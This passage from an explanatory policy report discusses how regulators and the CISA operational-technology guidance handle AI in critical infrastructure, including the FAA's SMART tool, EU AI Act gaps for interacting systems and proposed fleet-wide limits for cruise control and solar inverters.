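The FAA has since set out principles in its AI roadmap, but the joint standard for learned components, which would address training data and traceability, is still a draft. On staffing, the study pointed to a 2023 executive order meant to bring AI specialists into government, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The White House memorandum cited in the dispute over SMART now sets requirements for AI in air traffic control. SMART has made the FAA's double role a more immediate concern, because the agency chose the tool, uses it and is responsible for assessing its safety.

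Sector regulators' powers have the advantage of covering hand-written software as well as AI. NHTSA could oversee the Jeep recall, and FERC could order standards for data centres that disconnect from the grid at the same time, without first deciding whether the software was AI. But both agencies acted after something had gone wrong. Existing powers protect the public in advance only if an agency has the staff and test methods to use them.

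### Guidance for operators

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and Australia's cyber security centre was among its partners. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and power stations. The guidance has four principles:

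1. **Understand AI:** Operators should learn how it can fail, train their staff and preserve the skills needed to run the plant by hand.
2. **Consider whether to use it:** They should first check whether an established technology would do the job. Suppliers should disclose any AI in their products and let operators switch it off.
3. **Set up governance and testing:** Operators should assign responsibilities, test the system away from the live plant, and decide when to return to conventional control.
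4. **Build in oversight and fail-safes:** They should record the AI's inputs and outputs, keep a way to bypass it, and plan for its failure or an attack on it.

The agencies also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI, instead of giving the AI permanent access to that network. They want operators to limit AI that controls equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

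Some official guidance calls for comparing false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose an AI system checks a generator every day, and a failure is approaching on one day in 1,000. The system detects 99% of approaching failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other days. In 1,000 days it will give about one real warning and ten false ones. Operators who see mostly false alarms may stop responding, even though the system is 99% accurate.

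All of this guidance is voluntary. The agencies state that it creates no requirements and does not override existing law. A water company could ignore every recommendation unless another law or a contract required the same precautions. The guidance is most useful as a list of questions to settle with a supplier before signing a contract, while the operator still has bargaining power.

### Do the rules reach interactions and fleets?

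The EU's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to errors that arise when they interact with other systems. Where relevant, providers' monitoring after release must also include interactions with other AI. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines extend high-risk status to interconnected systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. That could cover several learned controllers that jointly run a water plant.

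The Act's definition of a safety component fits less well when nobody designed the systems to act together. Its second test concerns the effects of a component failing or malfunctioning. But each car in a line that amplifies a slowdown, or each inverter in a group that switches off together, may be working as intended. Even if the Act covered these products, an assessor could approve each one without finding the danger.

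The exemption for older systems also applies regardless of how many units are sold. The European Union explains that a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the duties begin can keep selling the same model without further assessment, as long as the design stays the same. A provider could sell one controller in November 2027 and 100,000 identical ones afterwards, and a shared error could then disable 100,000 sites at once. CISA and its partners say that AI can increase the risk of cascading failures by linking actions more tightly, but they address their advice to individual operators.

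The case for adding system-wide duties is that somebody has to look for dangers that no single company can see. Acting early can also be cheaper. Germany's retrofit of its solar inverters took years, whereas requiring varied disconnection thresholds in the original rules would have cost little. Grid regulators have shown that such duties are workable by setting rules for how equipment must respond to a disturbance.

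The main objection is that a manufacturer cannot control, or even know, what its competitors' products will do. If ten carmakers each offer three gap settings, a line of eight cars can have about 656 billion (30⁸) combinations. No carmaker could test them all, and a general duty to prevent harmful interactions would leave it unsure when it had done enough. Collecting every company's settings in one place would also create a target, and CISA and its partners warn that attackers could use centralised operational data to plan more precise attacks. A system-wide rule can also cause the problem itself, as Germany's single threshold for inverters did.

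These objections are strongest against a duty that makes each manufacturer responsible for the whole system. A regulator or grid operator could instead study the whole system and set limits that each manufacturer can test on its own product. For cruise control, the limit might require that a car never slow down by more than the car ahead did. Inverters might be required to respond gradually or to have a spread of thresholds. Manufacturers would also report how many copies of each software version were in use, so the regulator could simulate a shared failure and review the limits as the fleet grew.

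Grid operators can enforce such limits by refusing to connect equipment that doesn't meet them. Nobody has the same control over a motorway, so the limits would have to become part of vehicle approval.
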